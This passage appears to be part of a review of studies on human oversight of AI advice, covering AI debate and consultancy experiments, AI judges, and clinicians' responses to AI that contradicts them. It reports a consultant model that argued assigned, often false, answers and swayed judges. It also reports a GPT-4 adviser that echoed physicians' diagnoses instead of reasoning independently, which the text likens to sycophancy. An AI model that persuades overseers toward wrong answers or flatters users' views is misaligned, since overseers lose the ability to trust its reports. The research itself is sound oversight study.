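The AI systems in these datasets are also old. ChatGPT 3.5 judged the headlines, and a simple word-counting classifier judged the hotel reviews. Agarwal and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, then estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best division of labour between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every case to the AI. On tasks like that, a tiebreaker who overruled the AI would mostly be overruling correct answers.

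People may also defer much more to an AI agent that does the work and argues for its choices. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a 2026 trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When analysts had already taken a side, the agent's preference raised the rate at which they switched by an estimated 53 percentage points. The 86% is not an adoption rate, because these decisions had no right answer, but it makes it doubtful that the 34% from older systems holds for current ones.

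### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could separate the effect of holding a prior position from the effect of seeing the AI's answer by varying each independently. They would first have one group of people answer without help and pick out the cases where those people and the AI disagreed. They would then randomly assign new people to rule on these cases under four conditions.

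| | Sees the AI's answer | Doesn't see the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Records an answer first | Ordinary oversight | A second look at one's own answer |
| Records no answer first | A newcomer who knows the AI's view | A blind tiebreaker |

Berger and colleagues in effect compared the top left group with the bottom right. Comparing the two groups in the left column would show the effect of a recorded prior position when everyone sees the AI's answer, and comparing the two in the bottom row would show the effect of the AI's answer on people with no prior position to defend. Because a separate set of people determines which cases count as disputed, no group would consist only of people who had just got the case wrong. Some people in the top row would agree with the AI, which would dilute the effect of the prior position but keep the groups comparable.

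A further group could test whether the second person needs to make the final ruling or only advise. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), the original judge saw a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation and still made the decision. Judges accepted wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. A second opinion seems to make judges more reluctant to accept AI advice in general, which is the opposite of what a tiebreaker did in the ten datasets.

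Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* describes an experiment in which physicians received AI advice after an initial diagnosis, received it together with the clinical information, or received none. It lacks only the second look. The veterinary X-ray experiment in *Who Goes First?* covers the left column. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who recorded a diagnosis first were right 94% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96% for the others. When the AI was wrong, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 62%. Both differences fit the idea that people who record an answer first adopt the AI's answer less often and keep their own more often, but with only 19 participants they could easily be chance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) recommends that accountants record an estimate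 before seeing an AI's, but leaves open whether this prevents harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong answer.

In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis first were less likely than the others to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If overseers decide for themselves when to refer a disagreement to a tiebreaker, those with a recorded answer to defend may seldom do so. Referring disagreements automatically would avoid that problem.

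## AI debate experiments with judges who already hold a view

Researchers in scalable oversight have more often added a second AI system to argue for the opposite answer than used a tiebreaker, so the original judge still decides. This could help a judge who already holds a view, because the second system can argue against a wrong view or defend a right one that the first system attacks.

Many early debate experiments could not test the effect of judges' existing views because they gave judges little reason to hold any, for instance by asking about stories that only the debaters could read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many Americans had firm opinions. They surveyed 650 people and picked 68 as judges. Half accepted mainstream science on the pandemic, and the other half were sceptics who believed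 that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

Each judge read a claim, marked it true or false, and rated their confidence. After three rounds of written discussion with GPT-4o, the judge ruled again. The researchers knew the right answers from scientific articles, but the judges saw only the arguments. A judge's general outlook was a poor guide to specific claims. For example, a firm believer in masks might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne germs less well than surgical masks. Before the discussion, mainstream judges and sceptics were both right about 60% of the time.

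### Giving way to a single adviser

In 448 consultancy sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for a side that the researchers had assigned at random, so it was wrong about half the time. Accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The average hides large movements in both directions:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 135 | 89.6% |
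| Right | Contradicts the judge, wrongly | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Contradicts the judge, rightly | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Agrees | 90 | 18.9% |

In the two rows where the consultant contradicts the judge, the adoption rate is 74.7% and the retention rate is 49.3%. The pattern is nearly reversed in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues assembled, where people who received AI advice had an adoption rate of 34% and a retention rate of 80%.

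Judges changed their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which the consultant disagreed with them, and in 14% of those in which it agreed, although Rahman and colleagues write that contradiction often provoked resistance. In the disagreements, judges switched from wrong to right 62 times and from right to wrong 71 times, which reduced their right answers from 140 to 131. Accuracy fell because the judges were too willing to change their minds for a consultant that was wrong in most of these sessions.

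The same willingness to listen would have helped judges if the consultant had been right more often. At these rates, listening to the consultant beats ignoring it when the consultant is right in more than about 40% of disagreements, and here it was right in 37%. Above about 66%, judges would do better still by always accepting its answer. The small loss from consultancy therefore reflects how often the researchers made the consultant lie as much as it reflects the judges' behavior.

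It isn't clear why these judges were so much more compliant than the people in the older datasets. The consultant argued for three rounds, cited sources and answered questions, whereas the older systems mostly displayed a verdict. The judges also had no records or reputation to protect. Mainstream judges kept only 39.5% of the correct answers that the consultant argued against, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official sources also distrust a fluent machine, although the difference in the two groups' overall accuracy in consultancy could be due to chance.

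### What a second debater adds

In another 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Mainstream judges and sceptics each gained about seven percentage points. Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Sceptics were about five points more accurate, though their difference could be due to chance.

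The comparison somewhat favours debate. Every judge did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited back for the debates only 51 of the 68, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably better than average at weighing arguments.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided both problems by giving each person only one session. Their analysis covers 507 people. They also wanted subjects on which people hold weaker beliefs, so they picked ten real but little-known technologies, such as nuclear fusion in laboratories and mirror-image molecules. Participants first chose between a true and a false general statement about the technology, and about half chose the false one. Where the split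 was uneven, the researchers randomly dropped people from the larger group. Participants then chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

Debate raised accuracy on the specific statements from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

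The starting accuracy of 41.3% was below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. Someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and will more readily believe that the government merely funded research. Only 20% of the 45 people with a false general belief chose the true specific statement. The average would still have been 50% if true beliefs had helped as much as false ones hurt, but only 62% of the 47 people with a true belief chose correctly. Luck probably contributed too, since the consultancy group started at about 50%.

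People whose accuracy starts below chance can improve without learning anything. If all 92 had forgotten the debate and flipped a coin, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone is more than half of the reported gain. The changes of mind are better evidence. Of the 23 people who switched, 19 moved to the right answer, whereas random switching would have produced 13 or 14, so the debates did help people find the truth. Their advantage over consultancy is less certain, because the final nine-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of almost eight points.

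Counting the changes of mind in both studies shows where the benefit came from:

| Study | Protocol | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 69% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 85% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 56% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 89% |

Debate did better than consultancy in both studies because judges kept more of their right answers, but it did not correct a larger share of their wrong ones. Judges changed their minds in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies in the COVID-19 study, and in 25% and 43% in the technology study. This is plausibly because two opposing arguments partly cancel out, so the judge's first answer has more influence on the decision. When that answer was wrong, the truthful debater's advantage roughly offset the judge's greater tendency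 to keep it, but judges still kept more than half of their wrong answers.

Confident judges were harder to correct. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who began with low confidence corrected 62% of their wrong answers, while those who began with high confidence corrected 33%. In the technology study, accuracy among people with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after hearing a stronger AI argue for the truth.

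Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. In the technology study, average confidence on a scale of 0 to 100 rose by 16 points in consultancy, although accuracy did not improve, and by ten points in debate, where accuracy did improve. Rahman and colleagues measured the fit between confidence and accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their stated probabilities after consultancy were less accurate than answering "50%" every time.

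In the technology study, the researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. A well-informed judge might dispute one statement they counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. Neither study used debaters trained to win, so neither shows how far a debater rewarded for persuasion would learn to exploit a judge's beliefs.

### Whether corrections carry over to related questions

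If a debate changes what a judge believes about a subject, the judge should also do better on related questions that the debaters never discussed. Carro and colleagues tested this with a separate group of 89 people. For example, a participant might read the debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or test flight. A participant who now accepts that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can work out that it was probably a commercial flight.

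These readers were right 58.4% of the time afterwards, almost the same as people who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is thin, because the result is compatible with anything from 49% to 67%, which includes no benefit. The design also made transfer easy. The researchers had told every debater to argue in line with the general true or false statement, so each debate about a detail was partly a debate about the whole subject. In contrast, an overseer who is convinced by an AI about one patient's test result has much less reason to answer differently about the next patient.

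### Several judges instead of one

Grouping judges could dilute any one judge's prior belief. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted before and after the debate. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% under majority voting. It rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted votes by stated confidence, so that one confident judge could outvote two hesitant ones. That was the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study.

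Most of that improvement came from the debates, not the voting. Individual judges in a largely overlapping pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. If three judges with that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right 66.7% of the time, a larger gain than the actual groups achieved. The difference between weighted and unweighted voting was only two groups out of 72.

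Weighted voting after the debate was right 86% of the time in groups of judges where most members started with a true general belief, but only 44% of the time where most started with a false one. Voting reduces the damage from one judge's unusual belief, but it can't correct a false belief that most of the judges share. An organization that draws its panel from one department may therefore gain little from the extra judges.

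Discussion helped even less than voting. In another condition, small groups read a debate, answered alone, and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in a text chat with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, one person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

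### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. These models could already answer most of the questions in the technology study correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85% of the time before reading anything. To create judges that were wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

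| Judge | Told to hold the true belief | Told to hold the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, acting as judges, further towards whatever they already believed. Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its score fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the true belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the false one. This resembles a stronger version of the human results, in that a single adviser moved judges away from their first answer and a pair of debaters did not.

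The resemblance may be superficial, because the instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective. Results were still mixed when the models had no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

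Three small open models did worse, partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. When assigned the true belief, Gemma-3-4B was right 95% of the time if the true argument came first and 29% if it came second. Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. GPT-4o was right in about 78% of debates when given the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, compared with about 70% for the humans and for GPT-4o without a persona.

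Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels of three or seven, with a one-judge majority for one side of the question. The judges read a debate, answered, and then exchanged arguments. The main pattern was conformity. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%.

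Judges in the minority were no less likely to yield when they were right. On the panels of three without a consensus rule, lone judges with the true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while lone judges with the false belief adopted the right answer 18% of the time. The difference between these rates is too small to rule out chance, but lone judges clearly tended to yield. Those with the true belief were also more confident than those with the false belief.

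Requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, but the researchers counted the 4% of panels that never agreed as wrong, which could account for most of the drop. Panels that mixed different models and personas did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, and wrong minorities now adopted the correct answer more often than right minorities abandoned it. Because these panels varied the models and personas together, the results can't show which of the two helped.

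### Overseers who know the AI is usually right

In both studies the debaters argued for sides the researchers assigned. Recchia and colleagues instead used open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, and their participants knew that the AI was usually right. The binary questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The AI was right on exactly three quarters of them.

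In the preliminary experiment, 192 people estimated how likely each answer was, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before the chat. People started at 55% accuracy and finished at 69% without the arguments and 73% with them. The AI alone was 75% accurate.

The paired arguments made people less deferential. The chat multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about three on average, compared with about five without the arguments. People who had seen both arguments were more accurate when the AI was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Only a quarter of the questions could benefit, so even a 12-point improvement on those would raise the total by three points. Recchia and colleagues point to a similar result with AI judges, where seeing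 both sides improved performance when the model under evaluation was wrong but worsened it when the model was right.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Catching contradictions is a real oversight skill, but it would fail against an AI whose mistakes are consistent with each other or competently hidden.

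The main experiment gave overseers much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, revised their estimate, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This extra help made no overall difference, with accuracy at 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts later judged only 39% of the research questions likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

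Online research raised participants' confidence in the AI's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. This happened even among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One participant, whose final answer was wrong, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer" (quoted by Recchia and colleagues).

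That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose someone is 75% sure that the AI is right, and a search turns up a contradiction in 40% of cases where the AI is wrong and 5% of cases where it is right. Finding nothing should raise their confidence to 83%, and finding a contradiction should lower it to 27%. Across the cases where the AI is wrong, their average confidence should fall from 75% to about 60%. Average confidence in wrong answers cannot rise for anyone who correctly judges how much a search can reveal. It rose in the experiment, so participants must have overestimated their chance of finding an error, or treated evidence as support for the AI when it wasn't.

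Ten other people answered the same questions with online research but no AI, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. The group is tiny, but seeing the AI's answer may have made strong researchers less accurate as well as making weak ones more accurate.

Recchia and colleagues began this work because of a more encouraging result. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had found that people chatting with an AI answered difficult questions better than either could alone, and suggested that cross-examining the AI had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who answered incorrectly (5.6). The gap was larger in a replication with a stronger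 model (3.6 versus 5.8). The pattern did not appear on a reading-comprehension task.

They suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. This can make the pair more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even if no one notices a mistake. For example, a person who knows 30% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would be right 47.5% of the time. If the AI is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, and the person defers to it on the remaining 70% of questions, the pair's accuracy is 30% plus 60% of 70%, or 72%. If a later AI is still right 60% of the time but already knows everything the person knows, the pair's accuracy is only 60%, the same as the AI's alone.

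The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, since hard questions would lead to both longer chats and more mistakes. But they weaken the claim that cross-examination produced the gain. In the version they presented at the AAAI conference, Recchia and colleagues also caution that their results reveal little about stronger methods, such as debates of several rounds.

### Judges who argue and judges who only listen

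In a consultancy, as in ordinary oversight, a judge is also a party to the dispute when the AI contradicts them. In a debate, the judge may believe one of the answers but doesn't have to defend it, because a debater does, and this makes the judge less like a party. The debate results therefore show how a prior belief affects a judge, but they are little evidence of what happens when the judge must also admit to having been wrong.

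Even the consultancy judges had little to admit if they changed their minds, because they had recorded their first answers in private only minutes earlier and would never meet anyone those answers affected. A doctor who has explained a diagnosis to a patient has more reason to hold on to it, and usually more knowledge to justify doing so. Clinicians may therefore have a much higher retention rate than the 49.3% found for claims about COVID-19, and a lower adoption rate than 74.7%. However, Penda's clinical officers rejected fewer than a quarter of red alerts outright, which suggests that professionals can be compliant too.

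None of the three studies included people who judged without answering first, so none can show how much a judge with no recorded answer would gain. Carro and colleagues could have found out by adding a group that read the same debates and gave only a final answer. The comparison with Berger and colleagues' tiebreakers does not answer this question, because they heard no arguments.

The experiments are more useful for deciding when to give an overseer a second AI that argues the other side. In all three, hearing both sides made people less likely to abandon their first answer or to follow the AI. A second AI would therefore help an overseer who gives in too easily, like the judges in the COVID-19 consultancies, but it could do harm where overseers already reject too much correct advice, as they did in Berger and colleagues' datasets.

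## Clinicians ruling on AI advice that contradicts them: controlled studies

The ear endoscopy study by Yi and colleagues shows in detail how clinicians respond when an AI contradicts them, because it records the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis and the clinician's final diagnosis for every image. Three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents classified 100 images as showing one of two diseases or neither. In a second session, they also saw the AI's diagnosis, without a confidence score or an explanation.

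Of the clinicians' 1,300 first diagnoses, 499 differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these disagreements, and 95.9% of the answers they accepted were right. When they rejected it, their final diagnosis was right 31.7% of the time.

Almost anyone who rejects the advice of a 95% accurate AI will usually be wrong, so that last figure does not necessarily show stubbornness. The AI misclassified five images, so it was wrong in at most 65 of the 1,300 readings. Clinicians accepted a wrong answer in 16 disagreements, and rejected one and were right in another 33, so the AI was wrong in at least 49 of the 499 disagreements. It was therefore right in 434 to 450 of them, which puts the adoption rate between 84% and 87%. A similar calculation puts the retention rate at about 70%.

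Clinicians also rejected advice selectively. Their first answer had been right in only about 9% of the disagreements, so random rejections would have been right about 9% of the time, far below the actual 31.7%. The two rates give a *d′* of about 1.6, compared with about 0.43 for the advised people in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Clinicians still rejected too much advice, getting 412 of the disagreements right when accepting every AI answer would have got at least 434 right. They could have been attached to their own view, or they could have not known how accurate the AI was.

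| Group | First diagnosis right | AI's answer accepted | Adoption rate | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 79% | 66% | 76–79% | 90% |
| Senior residents | 65% | 84% | 90–94% | 94% |
| Junior residents | 54% | 80% | 82–85% | 87% |

Professors accepted the AI's answer least often, partly because the AI was wrong more often when it disagreed with them (17% to 20% of the time, compared with 7% to 11% for junior residents). Adoption rates, which exclude the cases where the AI was wrong, were much closer between professors and junior residents. Professors still adopted fewer correct answers than senior residents, who ended up more accurate than the professors. There were only three professors, so one unusually stubborn person could account for that.

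The study is also weak evidence of how people defend a decision. The clinicians had made their first diagnoses three months before the AI contradicted them and had not given them to any patient, and they spent a median of three seconds on each image. The researchers had excluded images on which their two expert annotators disagreed, so both the AI and the clinicians probably did better than they would with ordinary patients.

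### Endoscopists who overruled a correct AI

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and early cancers are easy to miss. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. The endoscopists disregarded a correct AI suggestion and ended up wrong in 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%).

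In 154 of those decisions, the examiner kept a wrong first answer. In the other 11, the examiner dropped a right answer that the AI supported. The 16% is also a share of all decisions, including the many where the examiner and the AI agreed throughout. When examiners were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 86 of 240 cases, or 36%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 50 of 70 cases, or 71%.

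Retention was therefore about the same as in the ear study, while adoption was less than half as high. These rates give a *d′* of 0.2, so the endoscopists could barely tell good advice from bad. The AI was right in 85% of the decisions, while the examiners were right in 69% without it and 74% with it. Roser and colleagues suggest that always following the AI would have corrected about 16% more cases but lost the 55 that examiners got right when the AI was wrong, for a net gain of about 11 percentage points.

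| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 71% | 68% |
| Adoption rate | 28% (16 of 57) | 38% (70 of 183) |
| Retention rate | 72% (13 of 18) | 71% (37 of 52) |

Experts were consistently more confident than non-experts, although their first answers were hardly more accurate. They also adopted fewer of the AI's correct answers, but that gap could be due to chance. When the AI was right and examiners changed their answers, 5 of the experts' 21 changes were from right to wrong, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76, a statistically significant difference. Roser and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. But in these cases the experts' first answers agreed with the AI's, so they can't have been defending those answers against it.

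Dislike of the software is an unlikely explanation, since experts rated it easier to use than non-experts did. In interviews, examiners often could give no reason for disregarding the AI except that it "did not feel right". The display may have mattered more, since the AI marked lesions with a heat map that sometimes flickered, whereas the ear clinicians saw a plain diagnosis. The heat map was stable in 82% of the cases where examiners corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those where they made a new mistake.

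### How a clinician's answer can change the AI's

In both endoscopy studies, the AI's answer was the same whatever the clinician had said, but a language model's answer can change when it receives the clinician's opinion along with the case.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 hardly helped physicians with difficult written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 they had customized to collaborate with physicians. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to two groups. One group gave the AI the case and could read its analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google,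 then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to produce its own analysis, compare it with the physician's answers and criticize both before the physician decided what to revise.

Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion after they answered, and 85% when they saw its analysis first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, the second opinion raised the score for these items in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

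Physicians may have held on to what they had already written, but the second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. They had instructed the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts made them doubt that it was doing so, so they compared the AI's lists in 29 cases from each group with the diagnoses physicians had given before consulting it. The AI's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI answered first, and in 48% when it received the physician's diagnoses first. For recommended next steps, the overlap was 24% and 52%, respectively.

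The sample is small, and the researchers planned the analysis only after noticing the problem. Including a physician's diagnoses on a longer list after seeing them also doesn't prove that the AI changed which diagnosis it ranked as most likely. But the difference in diagnoses is far too large to be chance, and it resembles sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

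A physician who doesn't know that an AI sometimes repeats the physician's answer will put too much weight on its agreement. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, the physician is right 75% of the time, and an independent AI is right 90% of the time. Agreement then raises the odds that the physician is right from 3 to 1 to 27 to 1. Now suppose that the AI repeats the physician's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. It agrees with 95% of the physician's right answers and 55% of the wrong ones, so agreement raises the odds to only about 5.2 to 1. A physician who assumes that the AI is independent will be about 96% sure of an answer that has about an 84% chance of being right.

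The AI in this example also objects to only 45% of the physician's wrong answers, whereas an independent AI would object to 90%. The adoption and retention rates cover only disagreements, so they miss the objections the AI never raised. An organization could find excellent rulings on the disagreements it sees while its AI raises half as many as it should.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that clinicians' input can make an AI's recommendations better or worse. It includes a prompt that tells the AI to begin by asking whether the clinician wants to share an assessment. If the clinician declines, the AI produces its own ranked diagnoses first. GPT-4 did not reliably work independently when instructed to, so software that withheld the clinician's answer until the AI had recorded its own would be safer than an instruction. Withholding it would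 be difficult with some tools. Penda's AI Consult, for example, checks the clinician's notes, which include the diagnosis and treatment.

### Giving way to wrong advice

The best-known experiment on excessive deference in medicine is the 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez calls the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

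These numbers exaggerate what happens in a clinic, because the experimenters made up the wrong suggestions and supplied far more of them than a working system would. Part of the gap also reflects the benefit of correct suggestions, not just the harm of wrong ones. The radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their opinion, so the study shows how easily a machine can shape a first judgment but not how often it overturns one already made.

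Newer experiments find smaller but still substantial effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in scenarios based on real hospital cases. For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its prediction. When shown these wrong predictions, they gave more unnecessary treatments and missed more necessary ones.

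Pathologists also sometimes abandoned correct answers they had already given. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 people who work in pathology estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images and repeated the task with an AI two weeks later. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing. The AI led participants to switch from the correct side to the wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, and from the wrong side to the correct one in 29. The harmful switches were 7% of all assessments, so they must be a larger share of the cases in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong.

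In the same experiment, the AI brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. An AI can improve numerical estimates but make the resulting yes-or-no decisions slightly worse if its errors fall near the threshold. The decisions matter more to an overseer who must accept or reject a test.

Training in AI may not prevent physicians from deferring to its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of such training, could consult a language model on six cases. Half of them received suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases, and reasoned less accurately as a result. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore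 be ordinary trust in advice.

### When the AI withholds its advice

An AI could avoid misleading clinicians by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with a second group of clinicians by hiding the AI's incorrect predictions, along with a few correct ones, and displaying a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Accuracy on the affected conditions was 55%, compared with 50% for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for those working without AI.

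The rate of unnecessary treatment returned to normal, but clinicians missed 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% without AI. They had confirmed before starting that a missing prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't, or focused on the conditions for which the AI did show a prediction. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers caught a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they used the AI. Clinicians can thus be less inclined to look for a problem when the AI gives no warning, whether it missed the problem or deliberately withheld a prediction.

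Withholding advice might also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) with 455 online participants, not clinicians, who made personal-finance decisions. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

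Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always given it. Among the other participants, acceptance was 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had withheld advice at random, so the remaining advice was no better. They found signs that self-rated experts tire of comparing every recommendation with their own judgment, and that a break helps. But they had also told participants that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, which is a good reason to take its advice more seriously.

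The AI in this experiment often recommended an option that was only as good as the participant's own, so acceptance here is not an adoption rate. If clinicians responded the same way, a hospital could make its specialists more receptive by giving advice selectively. It would have to weigh that benefit against the missed treatments in the respiratory study, where withholding advice was most helpful to clinicians who had used such tools before.

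### Clinging to the AI's position

An overseer can also become attached to an AI's answer. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 physicians treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome after every decision.

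Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They later rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the drug did nothing for anyone, but physicians still mostly trusted the labels and failed to realize this.

The physicians' choices helped to hide the error. At the treatment rates they chose, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because a larger share of the "highly sensitive" group got the drug. A physician who looked only at recovery rates would think the label was correct. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but they left few "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

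These physicians had given no earlier answer, so they would count as independent judges of the AI's classification, yet they handled the evidence much as people handle evidence about their own beliefs. Letting an AI answer first therefore does not remove the problem of a prior position. The clinician may just adopt the AI's position and protect it by the way they collect evidence.

### Why clinicians cling in one study and yield in another

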